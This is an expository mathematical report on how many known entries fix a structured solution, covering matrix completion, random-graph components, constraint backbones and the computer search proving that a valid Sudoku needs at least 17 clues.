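# How many known facts fix a structured solution: matrix completion, minimum-clue puzzles and sparse verification of AI systems

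## What it means for a few known facts to fix a solution

Some mathematical objects obey rules so strict that a small part of one determines the rest. In Sudoku, the printed digits and the rule that no digit repeats in a row, column or box leave only one way to fill the grid. In matrix completion, a data analyst knows a few entries of a large table, such as customers' film ratings, assumes that the whole table follows a simple pattern, and works out the missing entries from the known ones. Researchers in combinatorics, statistics and the theory of computation study their own versions of the problem, mostly under different names, but they all ask how many known parts are enough, which ones, and how anyone can tell. People now ask the same about AI systems, because these systems give far more answers than anyone can check, and it would help a great deal if a few verified answers settled the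 rest.

An *anchor* is a part of the solution whose value we know for certain, such as a printed digit in a puzzle or a revealed entry in a matrix. A *constraint* is a rule that every valid solution must obey. A *rival solution* is a different solution that obeys all the constraints and agrees with all the anchors. The anchors fix a solution when no rival solution exists.

### A matrix with one missing entry

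A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Its *rank* is the smallest number r for which every row is a sum of multiples of r fixed rows. In a matrix of rank one, all the rows are multiples of a single row.

Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix of rank one has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and we know only a, b and c. If a is not zero, the bottom row must be c/a times the top row, so d = bc/a. For example, if a = 2, b = 6 and c = 5, the multiplier is 5/2 and d must be 15.

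Now let a be 0. If b and c are both nonzero, no value of d gives rank one, so the three known entries contradict the constraint. If b is 6 and c is 0, every value of d works, because the rows (0, 6) and (0, d) are both multiples of (0, 1). Knowing the entries in these three positions was enough to fix the first matrix, but here it leaves infinitely many solutions.

Mathematicians use the word *generic* to set such exceptions aside. A statement holds generically when it holds for all solutions except a negligible set. If a rank-one matrix is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that a is exactly 0 is zero, so three entries generically determine the fourth. The exception still matters in practice because many real tables contain many zeros.

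The number is three because a 2 by 2 matrix of rank one has three *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent quantities needed to describe a solution. The top row takes two numbers, and the bottom row takes one multiplier. The same count works for an m by n matrix of rank r. Generically, one can choose the first r rows freely, which takes rn numbers. Each of the other m − r rows is a combination of those rows and takes r coefficients. The total is rn + r(m − r), or r(m + n − r). For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10, the total is 19,900 numbers, just under 2% of the million entries. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give this count as the minimum number of entries needed and warn that it will not in general be enough.

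The three known entries cannot test the constraint that the matrix has rank one, because whenever a is nonzero, some value of d satisfies it, whatever b and c are. If the true d is 14, the matrix does not have rank one, but the formula still returns 15. A solution is unique only relative to the constraints, and if they are false, the unique answer can be wrong.

### A Sudoku with sixteen cells

In the 4 by 4 version of Sudoku each row, each column and each of the four 2 by 2 blocks contains the digits 1 to 4 once. There are 288 completed grids, as Arnold, Field and colleagues (2013) recall in *Minimal Complete Shidoku Symmetry Groups*. Here are four clues and one of those grids:

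```
clues        solution

1 . . .      1 2 3 4
. . . 2      3 4 1 2
. . 4 .      2 1 4 3
. 3 . .      4 3 2 1
```

The four clues force every cell and so rule out the other 287 grids. The top right block already has a 2, so the 2 in the first row must go in the top left block, next to the 1. Column 2 already has a 3, so the 3 in the top left block goes below the 1, and the block's last cell is 4. The second row now reads 3, 4, blank, 2, so the blank is 1. The first row still needs 3 and 4, and column 3 already has a 4, so the 3 goes in column 3 and the 4 in column 4. Column 3 then needs a 2 at the bottom, and column 2 needs a 1 in the third row. The bottom row already has a 3, so the 3 in column 4 goes in the third row, with the 1 below it. The two remaining cells, in column 1, are 2 and 4 from top to bottom.

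Next, reveal twelve digits of the same grid instead of four, and leave blank only the cells where the first two rows cross columns 1 and 3:

```
clues        one solution   another

. 2 . 4      1 2 3 4        3 2 1 4
. 4 . 2      3 4 1 2        1 4 3 2
2 1 4 3      2 1 4 3        2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1      4 3 2 1        4 3 2 1
```

The 1s and 3s in the four blank cells can swap without breaking any rule, so the puzzle has two solutions. Four clues can fix a solution, but these twelve don't, because they all lie outside the cells where the two solutions differ.

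### Hitting every difference set

The *difference set* of two admissible solutions is the set of places where they disagree. Anchors leave a unique solution exactly when they include at least one place from every difference set between that solution and another admissible one.

Let G be the solution and A the set of places where the anchors sit. For any other admissible solution H, the difference set is the set of places where G and H disagree. H is a rival exactly when it agrees with G on all of A, which means that A contains no place in that difference set. A rival therefore exists if and only if A misses some difference set.

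A *hitting set* for a family of sets contains at least one element of every set in the family, and this report calls the fact above the hitting equivalence. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2013) proves it for Sudoku, where difference sets are called unavoidable sets. In the study of Latin squares, which are grids with row and column rules but no blocks, they are called trades. *How Many Clues To Give?* (Tjusila, Besançon and colleagues, 2023) adds that it is enough to hit the minimal difference sets, which are those with no smaller one inside them. The argument also applies outside Sudoku, because it needs only a list of places, a value in each, and a rule about which fillings are admissible.

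The equivalence makes lower bounds on the number of clues easy to find. The sixteen cells of the example grid split into four difference sets of four cells each: the first two rows crossed with columns 1 and 3, the same rows crossed with columns 2 and 4, and the same two patterns in the bottom half. No cell belongs to two of these sets, so three clues cannot hit all four, and the four clues above are the minimum for this grid. Hitting these four sets is not always enough to fix the solution, however. The four digits in the left half of rows 1 and 3 (1 and 2, then 2 and 1) hit all four sets, but none of them is a 3 or a 4, so swapping the 3s and 4s throughout the grid gives a rival solution. The cells that hold 3s and 4s also form a difference set, and these clues miss it.

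The same reasoning applies to the matrix example. In the matrix with rows (2, 6) and (5, 15), changing any one entry alone raises the rank, but any two can change together without raising it. Every pair of cells is therefore a difference set, so the anchors must include at least three of the four cells to hit every pair. In the matrix with rows (0, 6) and (0, 15), the 6 and the 15 can each change alone, so each is a difference set by itself. Both must be anchors, along with either of the zeros.

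A set of anchors that leaves exactly one solution is a *defining set*. It is also a *critical set* if removing any single anchor would allow more than one solution. Terminology varies, and *Playing Sudoku on random 3-regular graphs* (Dippel, Eide and colleagues, 2025) lists "defining sets", "determining sets" and "Sudoku sets" as names for the same thing.

A critical set need not be the smallest possible. A ring of five cells shows this, using a colouring from *Critical Sets for Sudoku and General Graphs* (Cooper and Kirkpatrick, 2013). Each cell takes one of three colours, neighbours must differ, and the solution is red, blue, red, blue, green. The first four cells form a critical set because the fifth touches a blue and a red, so it must be green, and removing any of the four allows another solution. But the second, third and fifth cells are enough to determine the solution. Someone who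 starts with many known cells and removes redundant ones until none can go may therefore end up with more than the minimum.

### Five meanings of "how many"

If a Sudoku setter can choose both the grid and the clues, the smallest number of clues that can fix a unique solution is four for the 4 by 4 game and 17 for the ordinary 9 by 9 game. In *Sudoku Squares and Chromatic Polynomials*, Herzberg and Murty indicate a proof that three clues never suffice for the 4 by 4 game. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario established the 9 by 9 minimum by an exhaustive computer search.

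A setter who starts with a particular solved grid may want to know the fewest clues that fix that grid, and this number can be much larger than the minimum over all grids. In *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, Eppstein and Zhang (2026) study grids of side n² as n grows. Clues in a quarter of the cells are enough for some of these grids, but for most, the share of cells that a setter can leave blank shrinks towards zero.

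Often nobody chooses the anchors. Customers, for example, rate the films they happen to have seen. The useful number is then how many randomly placed anchors are enough to fix the solution with high probability.

The hitting equivalence also gives the number of anchors that suffices wherever they are placed. If the solution has N places and its smallest difference set has s of them, N − s anchors can miss that set, but N − s + 1 anchors leave only s − 1 places open, too few to contain any difference set. In Sudoku s is at least 4, because a row or column with a single blank has only one digit left for it, so a difference set must include at least two cells in each of at least two rows. The example grid therefore needs 13 of its 16 cells to guarantee a single solution wherever the clues fall. For the 9 by 9 game, Tjusila and colleagues note that 77 clues can leave several solutions and 78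 never do, whereas 17 can be enough if they are well placed.

The remaining number concerns someone who does not know the solution and picks each anchor after seeing the earlier ones. In the matrix with rows (0, 6) and (0, 15), a plan fixed in advance to reveal the three entries a, b and c leaves d open. Someone who sees that a is 0 and b is 6 can instead choose d as the third entry, find 15, and conclude that c must be 0.

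Two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of rank one show how far apart these numbers can be. The first has no zeros, and the second has a single nonzero entry in an unknown position. Bandeira and colleagues use the second example to show that counting degrees of freedom is not enough. Rank one gives both matrices 1,999 degrees of freedom, and the counts are as follows.

| Entries needed | No zeros | One nonzero entry |
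|---|---|---|
| Fewest, for someone who knows the matrix | 1,999 | 1,999 |
| Random entries, for an even chance | about 8,000 | about 999,650 |
| However placed | 999,001 | 1,000,000 |
| Each choice depending on earlier answers | 1,999 | about 501,000 on average |

In the matrix with one nonzero entry, any cell in that entry's row or column can change while all the others stay the same. All 1,999 of these cells must therefore be anchors, and a random sample that omits even a few hundred of the matrix's cells will probably omit one of them. Choosing each cell based on those already seen roughly halves the work, because finding the nonzero entry takes half a million tries on average, and then only the rest of its row and column need to be checked. In the matrix without zeros, even 999,000 entries can fail to fix the solution if they leave out one whole row, since that row could be any nonzero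 multiple of the others. Random sampling does much better on this matrix because a sample of several thousand entries rarely misses a whole row or column. Results on recovering low-rank matrices from random samples therefore assume that the matrix's information is spread evenly.

### Unique, findable, provable

Anchors and constraints can fix a unique solution that is still hard to find. A division is enough to solve the 2 by 2 matrix, but Tjusila and colleagues note that solving Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the grids grow. A given method may also need more anchors to find the solution than are needed to make it unique.

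Finding a solution does not always prove that it is the only one. Someone who solves the four-clue puzzle by forced moves also proves that the answer is unique, because no step allowed an alternative. Someone who guesses may reach a correct grid without knowing whether another exists. Proving that the anchors suffice is harder than proving that they don't, because it requires excluding every other admissible solution rather than finding one. In the computation of Tjusila and colleagues, one part of the program selects clues and another searches for a different grid that fits them. A selection passes only if the search finds none.

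A solver can make steady progress on a puzzle that has more than one solution. Herzberg and Murty print a 9 by 9 puzzle in which the clues determine all but four of the cells. Those four hold two 4s and two 9s, which can be arranged in two ways.

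## Connected components that no anchor reaches

Anchors can determine most of a solution but not all of it, as in Herzberg and Murty's puzzle. A model much simpler than Sudoku shows how this happens. It has n statements, each true or false, and each constraint requires two of them to agree (both true or both false) or to disagree. For now, the constraints are all correct, so at least one solution exists.

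### One anchor for each component

Suppose that A agrees with B, B disagrees with C, and D disagrees with E. If A is an anchor and is true, then B is true and C is false. This doesn't determine which of D and E is true, because no constraint links them to the other three.

A *component* is a maximal group of statements that constraints link to one another, directly or through other statements. In the example, A, B and C form one component, and D and E form the other. One anchor fixes its whole component, because each constraint on the anchor gives the value of a neighbour, each constraint on that neighbour gives the value of another statement, and so on through the component. *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements* (Abbe, Bandeira and colleagues, 2014) uses the same model to sort a population into two communities from records of which pairs belong together, and it recovers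 the communities in the same way, by starting from one member and following the links.

Flipping every answer in a component without an anchor always gives a second solution. Each constraint in the component links two of its statements, and since both answers flip, the two still agree or disagree as before. The minimum number of anchors therefore equals the number of components, and k components without anchors together have 2^k solutions.

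Two solutions that differ at one statement must differ at all its neighbours, and so throughout its component. The minimal difference sets are therefore the components. Since components never overlap, someone who starts with too many anchors and drops redundant ones always ends with the minimum number, which was not true of the ring of five coloured cells. A version of the same rule applies to rank-one matrices without zeros, where each known entry links a row to a column.

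### A thousand statements with random constraints

Suppose that each pair among 1,000 statements has a constraint with the same small probability, chosen so that a statement has c constraints on average. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi analysed such random graphs in 1960 and found an abrupt change at c = 1, which *A View From The Bridge Spanning Combinatorics and Probability* (2021) states as a theorem. Below c = 1 the largest component has at most some multiple of log n statements, so no anchor reaches far. Above it, one component holds a fixed share x of all the statements, where

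x = 1 − e^(−cx).

A statement lies outside the largest component if it has no constraint with any of the xn statements inside. The probability that it has no constraint with a given one of them is 1 − c/n, so the probability that it has none with any of them is about e^(−cx). This must equal 1 − x, the fraction of statements outside the component. For c = 2 the solution is x = 0.797, so one anchor in the largest component fixes about 797 of 1,000 statements.

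About 203 statements remain outside the largest component. Each has on average c(1 − x), or 0.41, constraints with the others, and each constraint links two statements, so there are about 41 constraints in all. Small components almost never contain a loop, and k statements linked without a loop have exactly k − 1 constraints. Subtracting constraints from statements therefore gives the number of components outside the largest, about 203 − 41 = 162. *A conditional compound Poisson process approach to the sparse Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (Sun, 2023) gives a formula that yields the same figure, with a standard deviation of about 14.

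| Average constraints per statement | Statements in the largest component | Other components | Statements with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 797 | 162 | 135 |
| 4 | 980 | 19 | 18 |
| 7 | 999 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing every statement takes one anchor per component, which is about 163 anchors at c = 2, 20 at c = 4 and 2 at c = 7. At c = 2, the anchor in the largest component fixes 797 statements. Another 27 anchors, one for each small component with at least two statements, fix only 68 more in total. The remaining 135 statements have no constraints, so each must be an anchor itself.

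Most statements thus become fixed long before all of them do, and the gap is wider if the anchors are chosen at random. At c = 2, a random statement lies in the largest component four times out of five, so a few random anchors will almost certainly fix all 797 statements in it. But random anchors fix everything only once they include all 135 isolated statements, which on average takes about 994 of the 1,000. Adding constraints is also a slow way to connect the last statements. Going from c = 4 to c = 7 takes 1,500 more constraints and brings only about 19 more statements into the largest component. A random graph becomes connected only when c is near the natural logarithm of n, about 6.9 here.

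### A single link between two groups

Suppose a single constraint joins two groups of 500 statements, each well connected internally. The two groups form one component, so one anchor is enough, but only if the joining constraint is correct. If someone has recorded "agree" where the truth is "disagree", an anchor in the first group gives wrong answers for all 500 statements in the second, without producing a contradiction.

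Frank Harary proved in the 1950s, for a question in social psychology, that agree/disagree constraints are consistent exactly when every loop contains an even number of disagreements (Zaslavsky 2013, *Matrices in the Theory of Signed Simple Graphs*). If A agrees with B and B with C, a constraint that makes A and C disagree closes a loop with one disagreement, which reveals the error. A single constraint joining two groups lies on no loop, so no other constraint can check it. Counting components, one anchor is enough for the joined groups, but a second anchor in the other group is the only way to test the link.

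In *Statistical analysis of edges and bredges in configuration model networks*, Bonneau, Biham and colleagues (2020) call a link a *bredge* if removing it splits its component, and they calculate how common bredges are in random networks. In the largest component of the random graph above, a constraint is a bredge if only one of its ends would stay attached without it. The share of constraints that are bredges is therefore 2(1 − x)/(2 − x), which is about a third at c = 2 and under 4% at c = 4. Most of these links matter little, since at c = 2 a bredge cuts off fewer than two statements on average. Two large groups joined by a single link are very unlikely in a random graph, but they are easy to imagine among statements that come in separate topics. Abbe and colleagues show that connectedness is no longer enough when errors are spread over many of the relations.

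### When being connected is not enough

One anchor could fix a whole component because, for every constraint, knowing the value of either statement was always enough to determine the value of the other. Many constraints don't allow this.

One anchor per connected component may not be enough when cells can take three values. Suppose that cells take colours and that linked cells must differ. With two colours, this is the agree/disagree model with disagreements only, and *Graphs with Sudoku number n-1* (2022) restates the result that one coloured cell suffices exactly when the graph is connected and two colours can fill it. With three colours, a cell with only one neighbour always has two colours open to it, so it must be an anchor. In a star, where every outer cell is linked only to the centre, all the outer cells must be anchors, so a connected graph of n cells can need n − 1 anchors. These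 anchors determine the centre's colour if they include two different colours. *The k-Sudoku Number of Graphs* (Nair, Lakshmanan and Arumugam, 2025) determines which two-colourable graphs need n, n − 1 or n − 2 anchors when there is a third colour.

Constraints of the form "if A then B" carry a value only some of the time. If A is true, B is true, and if B is false, A is false. If A is false or B is true, nothing follows about the other. Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems*, give an example from BusyBox, a program that packs many standard Linux tools into one small file. Six of its optional features obey these rules:

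- A static build excludes a position-independent build.
- The shared library excludes a static build, a position-independent build and the preference for built-in tools.
- Two further features each require the shared library.

Ten combinations satisfy the rules. If the static build is on, the position-independent build, the shared library and the two features that require the library must all be off, so one anchor fixes five of the six features. If the static build is off, no other feature is fixed, and eight combinations remain. The number of features an anchor fixes can therefore depend on its value, even when the links are the same.

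Under the same constraints, the number of anchors needed can range from one to every statement, depending on which statements are true. Suppose statement A implies each of 999 others. If all 1,000 are true, anchoring A fixes the rest. If A is false and the other 999 are true, any one of the 1,000 could change alone without breaking a constraint, so every statement must be an anchor.

In a chain where each statement implies the next, two anchors always suffice: the last false statement and the first true one. Two true statements near the end of the chain would fix almost nothing, so the position of the anchors matters more than their number. A few well-placed answers can also fix a rule that answers yes when a weighted sum of n yes/no inputs reaches a threshold. Such a rule gives 2^n answers, one for each combination of inputs. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers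 of Boolean threshold functions*, shows that the answers needed to single out the rule are exactly those that could each be flipped alone to give another rule of this kind. There are always at least n + 1 of them and on average at most 2n. With ten inputs, an average of at most 20 of the 1,024 answers fix the rest.

Constraints on three statements also weaken the link between connectedness and uniqueness. Suppose that an even number of A, B and C are true. Knowing A alone leaves two possibilities for B and C, so the constraint determines one statement's value only when the other two are known. For random constraints on triples, *The Order of the Giant Component of Random Hypergraphs* puts the threshold for a giant component at the point where each statement appears in an average of half a constraint. For 1,000 statements, that is about 167 constraints, since each constraint covers three statements.

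With 500 such constraints, the reasoning used for pairs gives a largest component of about 756 statements and 493 constraints. Each constraint at most halves the number of solutions, so fixing this component takes at least 756 − 493 = 263 anchors. *The solution space geometry of random linear equations* (Achlioptas and Molloy, 2011) describes a large core that appears at about 818 constraints, in which every statement has at least two constraints. Until there are about 917 constraints, the core has more statements than constraints, and so a vast number of solutions.

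Constraints on three statements can also make anchors unnecessary. Flipping every answer in a component changes three answers in each constraint, so an even number of truths becomes odd and the flipped answers are no longer another solution. For example, if every group of three among four statements must include an even number of truths, all four are false, and nobody has to verify any of them.

### The backbone

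Since components no longer show what the anchors have fixed, we need a measure that works for any constraints. The *backbone* is the set of statements that have the same value in every solution that obeys the constraints and agrees with the anchors. Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues used the word in *2+p-SAT* for variables whose values "cannot vary from solution to solution". The solution is unique exactly when the backbone contains every statement. In the agree/disagree model, the backbone consists of the components with an anchor, so one anchor in the largest component at c = 2 gives a backbone of 797 statements. In the BusyBox example, the backbone has five features when the static build is on and one when the static build is off.

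Constraints alone can fix the values of some variables, called the backbone, before there are any anchors. Cambelo and colleagues report that the Linux kernel has 4,766 "dead" features, which no valid configuration can include. Kilby, Slaney and colleagues (2005), in *Backbones and Backdoors in Satisfiability*, measured backbones in random problems with 100 yes/no variables and 430 constraints, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. On average, about 54 of the 100 variables had only one possible value.

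For if-then constraints, anyone who has a solution can find the backbone quickly by following chains of implications. *The number of random 2-SAT solutions is asymptotically log-normal* (2024) describes these chains and notes that if A leads to C, then not-C leads to not-A. For richer constraints, Kilby and colleagues prove that no fast method can always find even a fixed fraction of the backbone unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

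The backbone contains only statements that have the same value in every remaining solution, so it excludes a statement that is true in all but one of a million. It also leaves out what we know about relations between statements. In the agree/disagree model, a connected group of 500 statements without an anchor has an empty backbone, and so does a set of 500 statements with no constraints. But the connected group has two solutions, while the unconstrained set has 2^500. Anchoring one statement would fix all 500 in the connected group, but only that statement in the unconstrained set.

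## The proof that a Sudoku needs at least 17 clues

The rules of Sudoku link every cell to 20 others, so the whole grid is one component, but a single clue doesn't fix any other cell. Finding the minimum number of clues therefore requires working with the difference sets directly.

A Sudoku puzzle is *valid* if it has exactly one solution. Anyone can confirm that a particular 17-clue puzzle is valid by solving it and checking that there is no other solution. Showing that 16 clues never suffice is much harder, because it means showing that every choice of 16 clues from every completed grid allows a second solution. This also rules out fewer clues, since adding a correct digit to a valid 15-clue puzzle would give a valid 16-clue puzzle. McGuire and colleagues excluded 16 clues with a computer search that ran through 2011. They posted the result on 1 January 2012, and *Experimental Mathematics*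 published it in 2014.

### What one can prove by hand

Seven clues contain at most seven different digits, so at least two digits, say 8 and 9, are missing. Swapping the 8s and 9s in a solution gives a second solution that agrees with all the clues. The clues of a valid puzzle must therefore include at least eight different digits, which requires at least eight clues.

In 2013 nobody had a proof without a computer that eight clues are too few for every grid. McGuire and colleagues point out that the proof is easy for grids that contain certain patterns. Suppose the top three rows look like this, with the other digits left out:

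```
1 . .   2 . .   3 . .
2 . .   3 . .   1 . .
3 . .   1 . .   2 . .
```

Swapping the 1s and 2s in only these three rows keeps the grid correct, and so does swapping them in only the other six. A valid puzzle therefore needs a clue that is a 1 or a 2 in the top three rows and another in the six rows below. The same holds for 1 and 3, and for 2 and 3. If there are only eight clues, they show eight different digits, so any two of the clues 1, 2 and 3 would have to lie on opposite sides of the line under row 3. This is impossible, because at least two of the three must lie on the same side.

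At the other end of the scale, 77 clues can leave two solutions. The following grid comes from McGuire and colleagues, with its digits renamed so that the first row reads 1 to 9:

```
1 2 3   4 5 6   7 8 9
5 6 7   9 1 8   2 4 3
8 4 9   7 3 2   5 6 1

4 7 2   6 8 3   1 9 5
6 9 5   1 2 7   8 3 4
3 8 1   5 4 9   6 7 2

2 3 4   8 6 1   9 5 7
9 1 6   3 7 5   4 2 8
7 5 8   2 9 4   3 1 6
```

Row 1 has a 1 in column 1 and a 5 in column 5, and row 2 has the same two digits swapped. If these four cells are blank and the other 77 digits are clues, the puzzle has two solutions, because the 1s and 5s can trade places. With 78 clues, the three blank cells are too few to contain a difference set, so any 78 correct clues give a valid puzzle.

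For a single grid, counting difference sets that share no cell can give a much better lower bound than eight. In rows 2 and 3 of the grid above, the 4s and 6s in columns 2 and 8 can swap, as can the 7s and 9s in columns 3 and 4 and the 1s and 3s in columns 5 and 9. In the three remaining columns, both rows hold the digits 2, 5 and 8, so the rows can swap their entries there too. No two of these four difference sets share a cell, so every valid puzzle for this grid has at least four clues in rows 2 and 3.

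Rows 5 and 6 split into three difference sets in the same way, and so do rows 8 and 9. Another three sets of four cells lie in the rows not yet used:

- the 2s and 4s in columns 1 and 3 of rows 4 and 7
- the 6s and 8s in columns 4 and 5 of rows 4 and 7
- the 7s and 9s in columns 7 and 9 of rows 1 and 7

That makes 13 sets, no two of which share a cell, so this grid needs at least 13 clues. McGuire's team also proved by hand that one very regular grid needs at least 18, by splitting it into nine sets of nine cells and showing that each set needs at least two clues. But every grid needs its own list of sets, and there are more than six sextillion grids.

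### From 6.7 sextillion grids to 5.5 billion

Bertram Felgenhauer and Frazer Jarvis counted 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 completed grids. *Counting, Symmetries and Equivalence Classes of Sudoku Grids* (2026) explains the method. With the top left box fixed, there are 2,612,736 ways to fill the other two boxes in the top three rows. Many of these leave the same number of ways to complete the six rows below. For example, the rows below are affected by which three digits are in each column above, but not by the order of those digits. A computer therefore has to count the completions for only one arrangement from each group that shares the same number.

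Most of these grids are versions of one another. The following changes turn any correct grid into another correct grid:

- relabelling the digits, in 362,880 ways
- reordering the three bands of three rows, and the rows within each band, in 1,296 ways
- doing the same with the columns, in 1,296 ways
- reflecting the grid in its diagonal, or not

Together they give 362,880 × 1,296 × 1,296 × 2, or 1,218,998,108,160, transformations. If a grid has a valid 16-clue puzzle, applying any of these transformations to the clues gives a valid 16-clue puzzle for the transformed grid. The search therefore has to cover only one grid from each class of equivalent grids.

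Dividing the number of grids by the number of transformations gives about 5,472,448,000 classes. The true number is about 282,000 higher because some transformations leave a few very regular grids unchanged, which makes those grids' classes smaller. Ed Russell and Jarvis calculated the exact number, 5,472,730,538, in 2006 using Burnside's lemma. By this theorem, the number of classes equals the average number of grids that a transformation leaves unchanged. Kjell Fredrik Pettersen later obtained the same number independently.

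The search needed the grids themselves as well as their number. McGuire and colleagues used a program by Glenn Fowler that lists one grid from each class, the smallest when read as an 81-digit number. The compressed list fitted on a single DVD. To make sure the list was complete, they checked that every grid was the smallest in its class and that the grids were in strictly increasing order, so no class could appear twice. Since the list had exactly as many grids as there are classes, no class was missing.

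### Difference sets with at most 12 cells

There are about 3.4 × 10^16 ways to choose 16 cells from the 81 in a Sudoku grid. The solver McGuire's team used could test more than 50,000 candidate puzzles a second, but at that speed, testing every choice for a single completed grid would take about 21,000 years.

The hitting equivalence removes nearly all of this work. A valid puzzle has a clue in every difference set, so the program, called *checker*, tests only those choices of 16 cells that hit every set on a list. It makes the list by comparing the grid with every rearranged form of 525 patterns, most of which Russell had compiled. A typical grid has around 360 difference sets of up to 12 cells, the size these patterns cover, though some grids have fewer than 200 and some as many as 500.

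The program ignores difference sets larger than 12 cells. This can't cause it to miss a valid puzzle, because a valid puzzle hits every difference set, including the ones on the list. It can only let through some choices that miss a larger set, and the solver rejects those by finding a second solution. The 12-cell limit is a compromise on speed, and adding sets of 13 cells barely changed the running time.

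For the same reason, the list of patterns doesn't have to be complete. Lin and Wu note in *An Efficient Approach to Solving the Minimum Sudoku Problem* that nobody had proved that the 2006 version of *checker* included every pattern of 10, 11 or 12 cells. A missing pattern only slows the search, but a wrong one could make the program miss a puzzle by requiring a clue where none is needed. *Checker* therefore blanks out each set it finds and uses the solver to confirm that the remaining digits allow more than one solution.

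### Searching for 16 cells that hit every set

The program builds its candidates one clue at a time. It takes a small difference set that contains none of the clues chosen so far, and tries each cell of that set as the next clue. Every valid puzzle has a clue in the set, so at least one of these choices leads towards it. If fewer than 16 clues already include a cell from every listed set, the program adds the remaining clues in all possible ways.

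This alone would produce most candidates many times. If cells a and b both belong to the first set, the program might choose a first and b later, or b first and a later. It therefore goes through the cells in a fixed order, and once it has finished with a, it excludes a from the branches that start with b or any later cell. This misses no puzzles, because any puzzle that contains a has already turned up in the branch for a.

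The program saved the most time by abandoning hopeless branches early. Suppose it has chosen 13 clues for the grid above, none of them in rows 2 or 3. Those two rows contain four difference sets, no two of which share a cell. The three remaining clues can't hit all four, so the program can abandon the branch without trying any of the remaining choices. A simple search would detect the failure only after placing the sixteenth clue.

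*Checker* looks for such groups of sets before the search begins. It stores groups of two, three, four and five difference sets that share no cell, including up to 32,768 groups of four, and records which groups the clues have already hit. After 12 clues, it drops the branch if any group of five is still untouched. After 13, 14 and 15 clues, it does so if any group of four, three or two, respectively, is untouched. McGuire and colleagues call this the key to making the search feasible, and they point out that it isn't specific to Sudoku. The same shortcut works for any problem that involves finding a small hitting set.

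Lin and Wu used the same observation to make the 2006 program about 129 times faster. Their program keeps looking for separate difference sets during the search, while the new *checker* prepares its groups once for each grid. The table compares both teams' timings with the brute-force figure. The times are for one processor core, but the processors differed.

| Method | One grid | All 5.47 billion grids |
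|---|---|---|
| Testing every choice of 16 cells | 21,000 years | about 10^14 years |
| *Checker*, 2006 version | 30 minutes | 311,000 years |
| Lin and Wu's version | 14 seconds | 2,417 years |
| *Checker*, final version | 3.6 seconds | about 800 years |

The search used 7.1 million core-hours, or about 800 years on a single core, on a cluster at the Irish Centre for High-End Computing. Some of this time went on earlier, slower versions of the new program. Enumerating hitting sets accounted for about 95% of the work in searching a typical grid. The solver found a second solution for every candidate, so no 16-clue puzzle exists.

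### The evidence before the search

By 2011 few specialists expected a valid 16-clue puzzle to exist. Gordon Royle, a mathematician at the University of Western Australia, had collected 49,151 valid puzzles with 17 clues, no two of them equivalent. A misprint can give such a puzzle many solutions. When *Nature* reproduced McGuire and colleagues' example puzzle with two digits out of place, the printed version had 9,734 solutions, according to the website SudokuWiki.

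Royle's collection also contained indirect evidence against a 16-clue puzzle. Such a puzzle would leave 65 cells blank, and filling in any one of them correctly would give a different valid puzzle, so the solution grid would contain at least 65 puzzles with 17 clues. The most anyone had found in one grid was 29, and the next highest count was 20. The grid with 29 was the favourite candidate for containing a 16-clue puzzle, and the first version of *checker* began as an attempt to search it.

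This argument depends on the collection being nearly complete. Lin, Wu and Wei report that no new 17-clue puzzles had turned up since 2009. McGuire's team searched a random sample of one grid in 5,000 for 17-clue puzzles. Royle's puzzles belong to 46,294 different grids, so if no others exist, the sample should contain about 9.3 of them. The search found nine, which agrees well but is a small number. If a quarter of all such grids had been missing from the collection, a sample of this size would still have contained nine or fewer about one time in five, and even one missing grid could have held a counterexample.

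The minimum was also known, or became known during the search, for three smaller boards:

| Board | Blocks | Completed grids | Fewest clues | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 2 by 2 | 288 | 4 | 25% |
| 6 by 6 | 2 by 3 | 28,200,960 | 8 | 22% |
| 8 by 8 | 2 by 4 | 29,136,487,207,403,520 | 14 | 22% |
| 9 by 9 | 3 by 3 | 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 | 17 | 21% |

Christoph Lass settled the minimum number of clues for the 8 by 8 board in November 2011. He generated every essentially different puzzle with 13 clues and found that none had a unique solution, whereas *checker* searches inside completed grids.

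McGuire and colleagues noticed a pattern in these numbers. For a board of side n, they multiply n by n + 2, then by n + 4 and so on, until the product exceeds the number of completed grids. The number of factors equals the minimum number of clues. On the 4 by 4 board, 4 × 6 × 8 is 192, which is less than 288, and a fourth factor brings the product to 1,920, so the rule gives 4. It also matches the minimums of 8, 14 and 17 for the other boards. They offer no reason why the rule should work, so these four matches are weak support for using it to make predictions.

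### How far one can trust the search

If the theorem is false, the program must have overlooked a 16-clue puzzle. It could have done so by using a false difference set, rejecting a valid puzzle at the end, or skipping a branch that it should have followed. *Checker* tests each difference set to guard against the first error. To guard against the second, it stores two solutions for every rejected candidate and confirms that both are correct, fit the clues and differ from each other. It has no comparable safeguard against the third, because a skipped branch leaves nothing to inspect.

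The best evidence on skipped branches is a test in which McGuire's team changed the program as little as possible to search for 17-clue puzzles and ran it on every grid known to contain one. The program found all the known puzzles. With so many cases, the test would almost certainly have exposed a fault that often discarded valid puzzles, but it might have missed one that affected only the 16-clue version or only very unusual grids. The team also replaced the program five times during the year, though it repeated its tests before each change.

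A post on Oxford University Press's blog advised caution until other researchers had examined the details. The strongest confirmation came from Taiwan, where Lin and Wu's group had begun its own search in October 2010 on volunteers' computers. The search had covered about a quarter of the grids by the end of 2011 and continued after the Irish announcement. sudoku@vtaiwan (2013), the project's closing message to its volunteers, reports that the search ended on 5 September 2013 without finding a 16-clue puzzle, after using about 3,300 core-years from 4,378 contributors.

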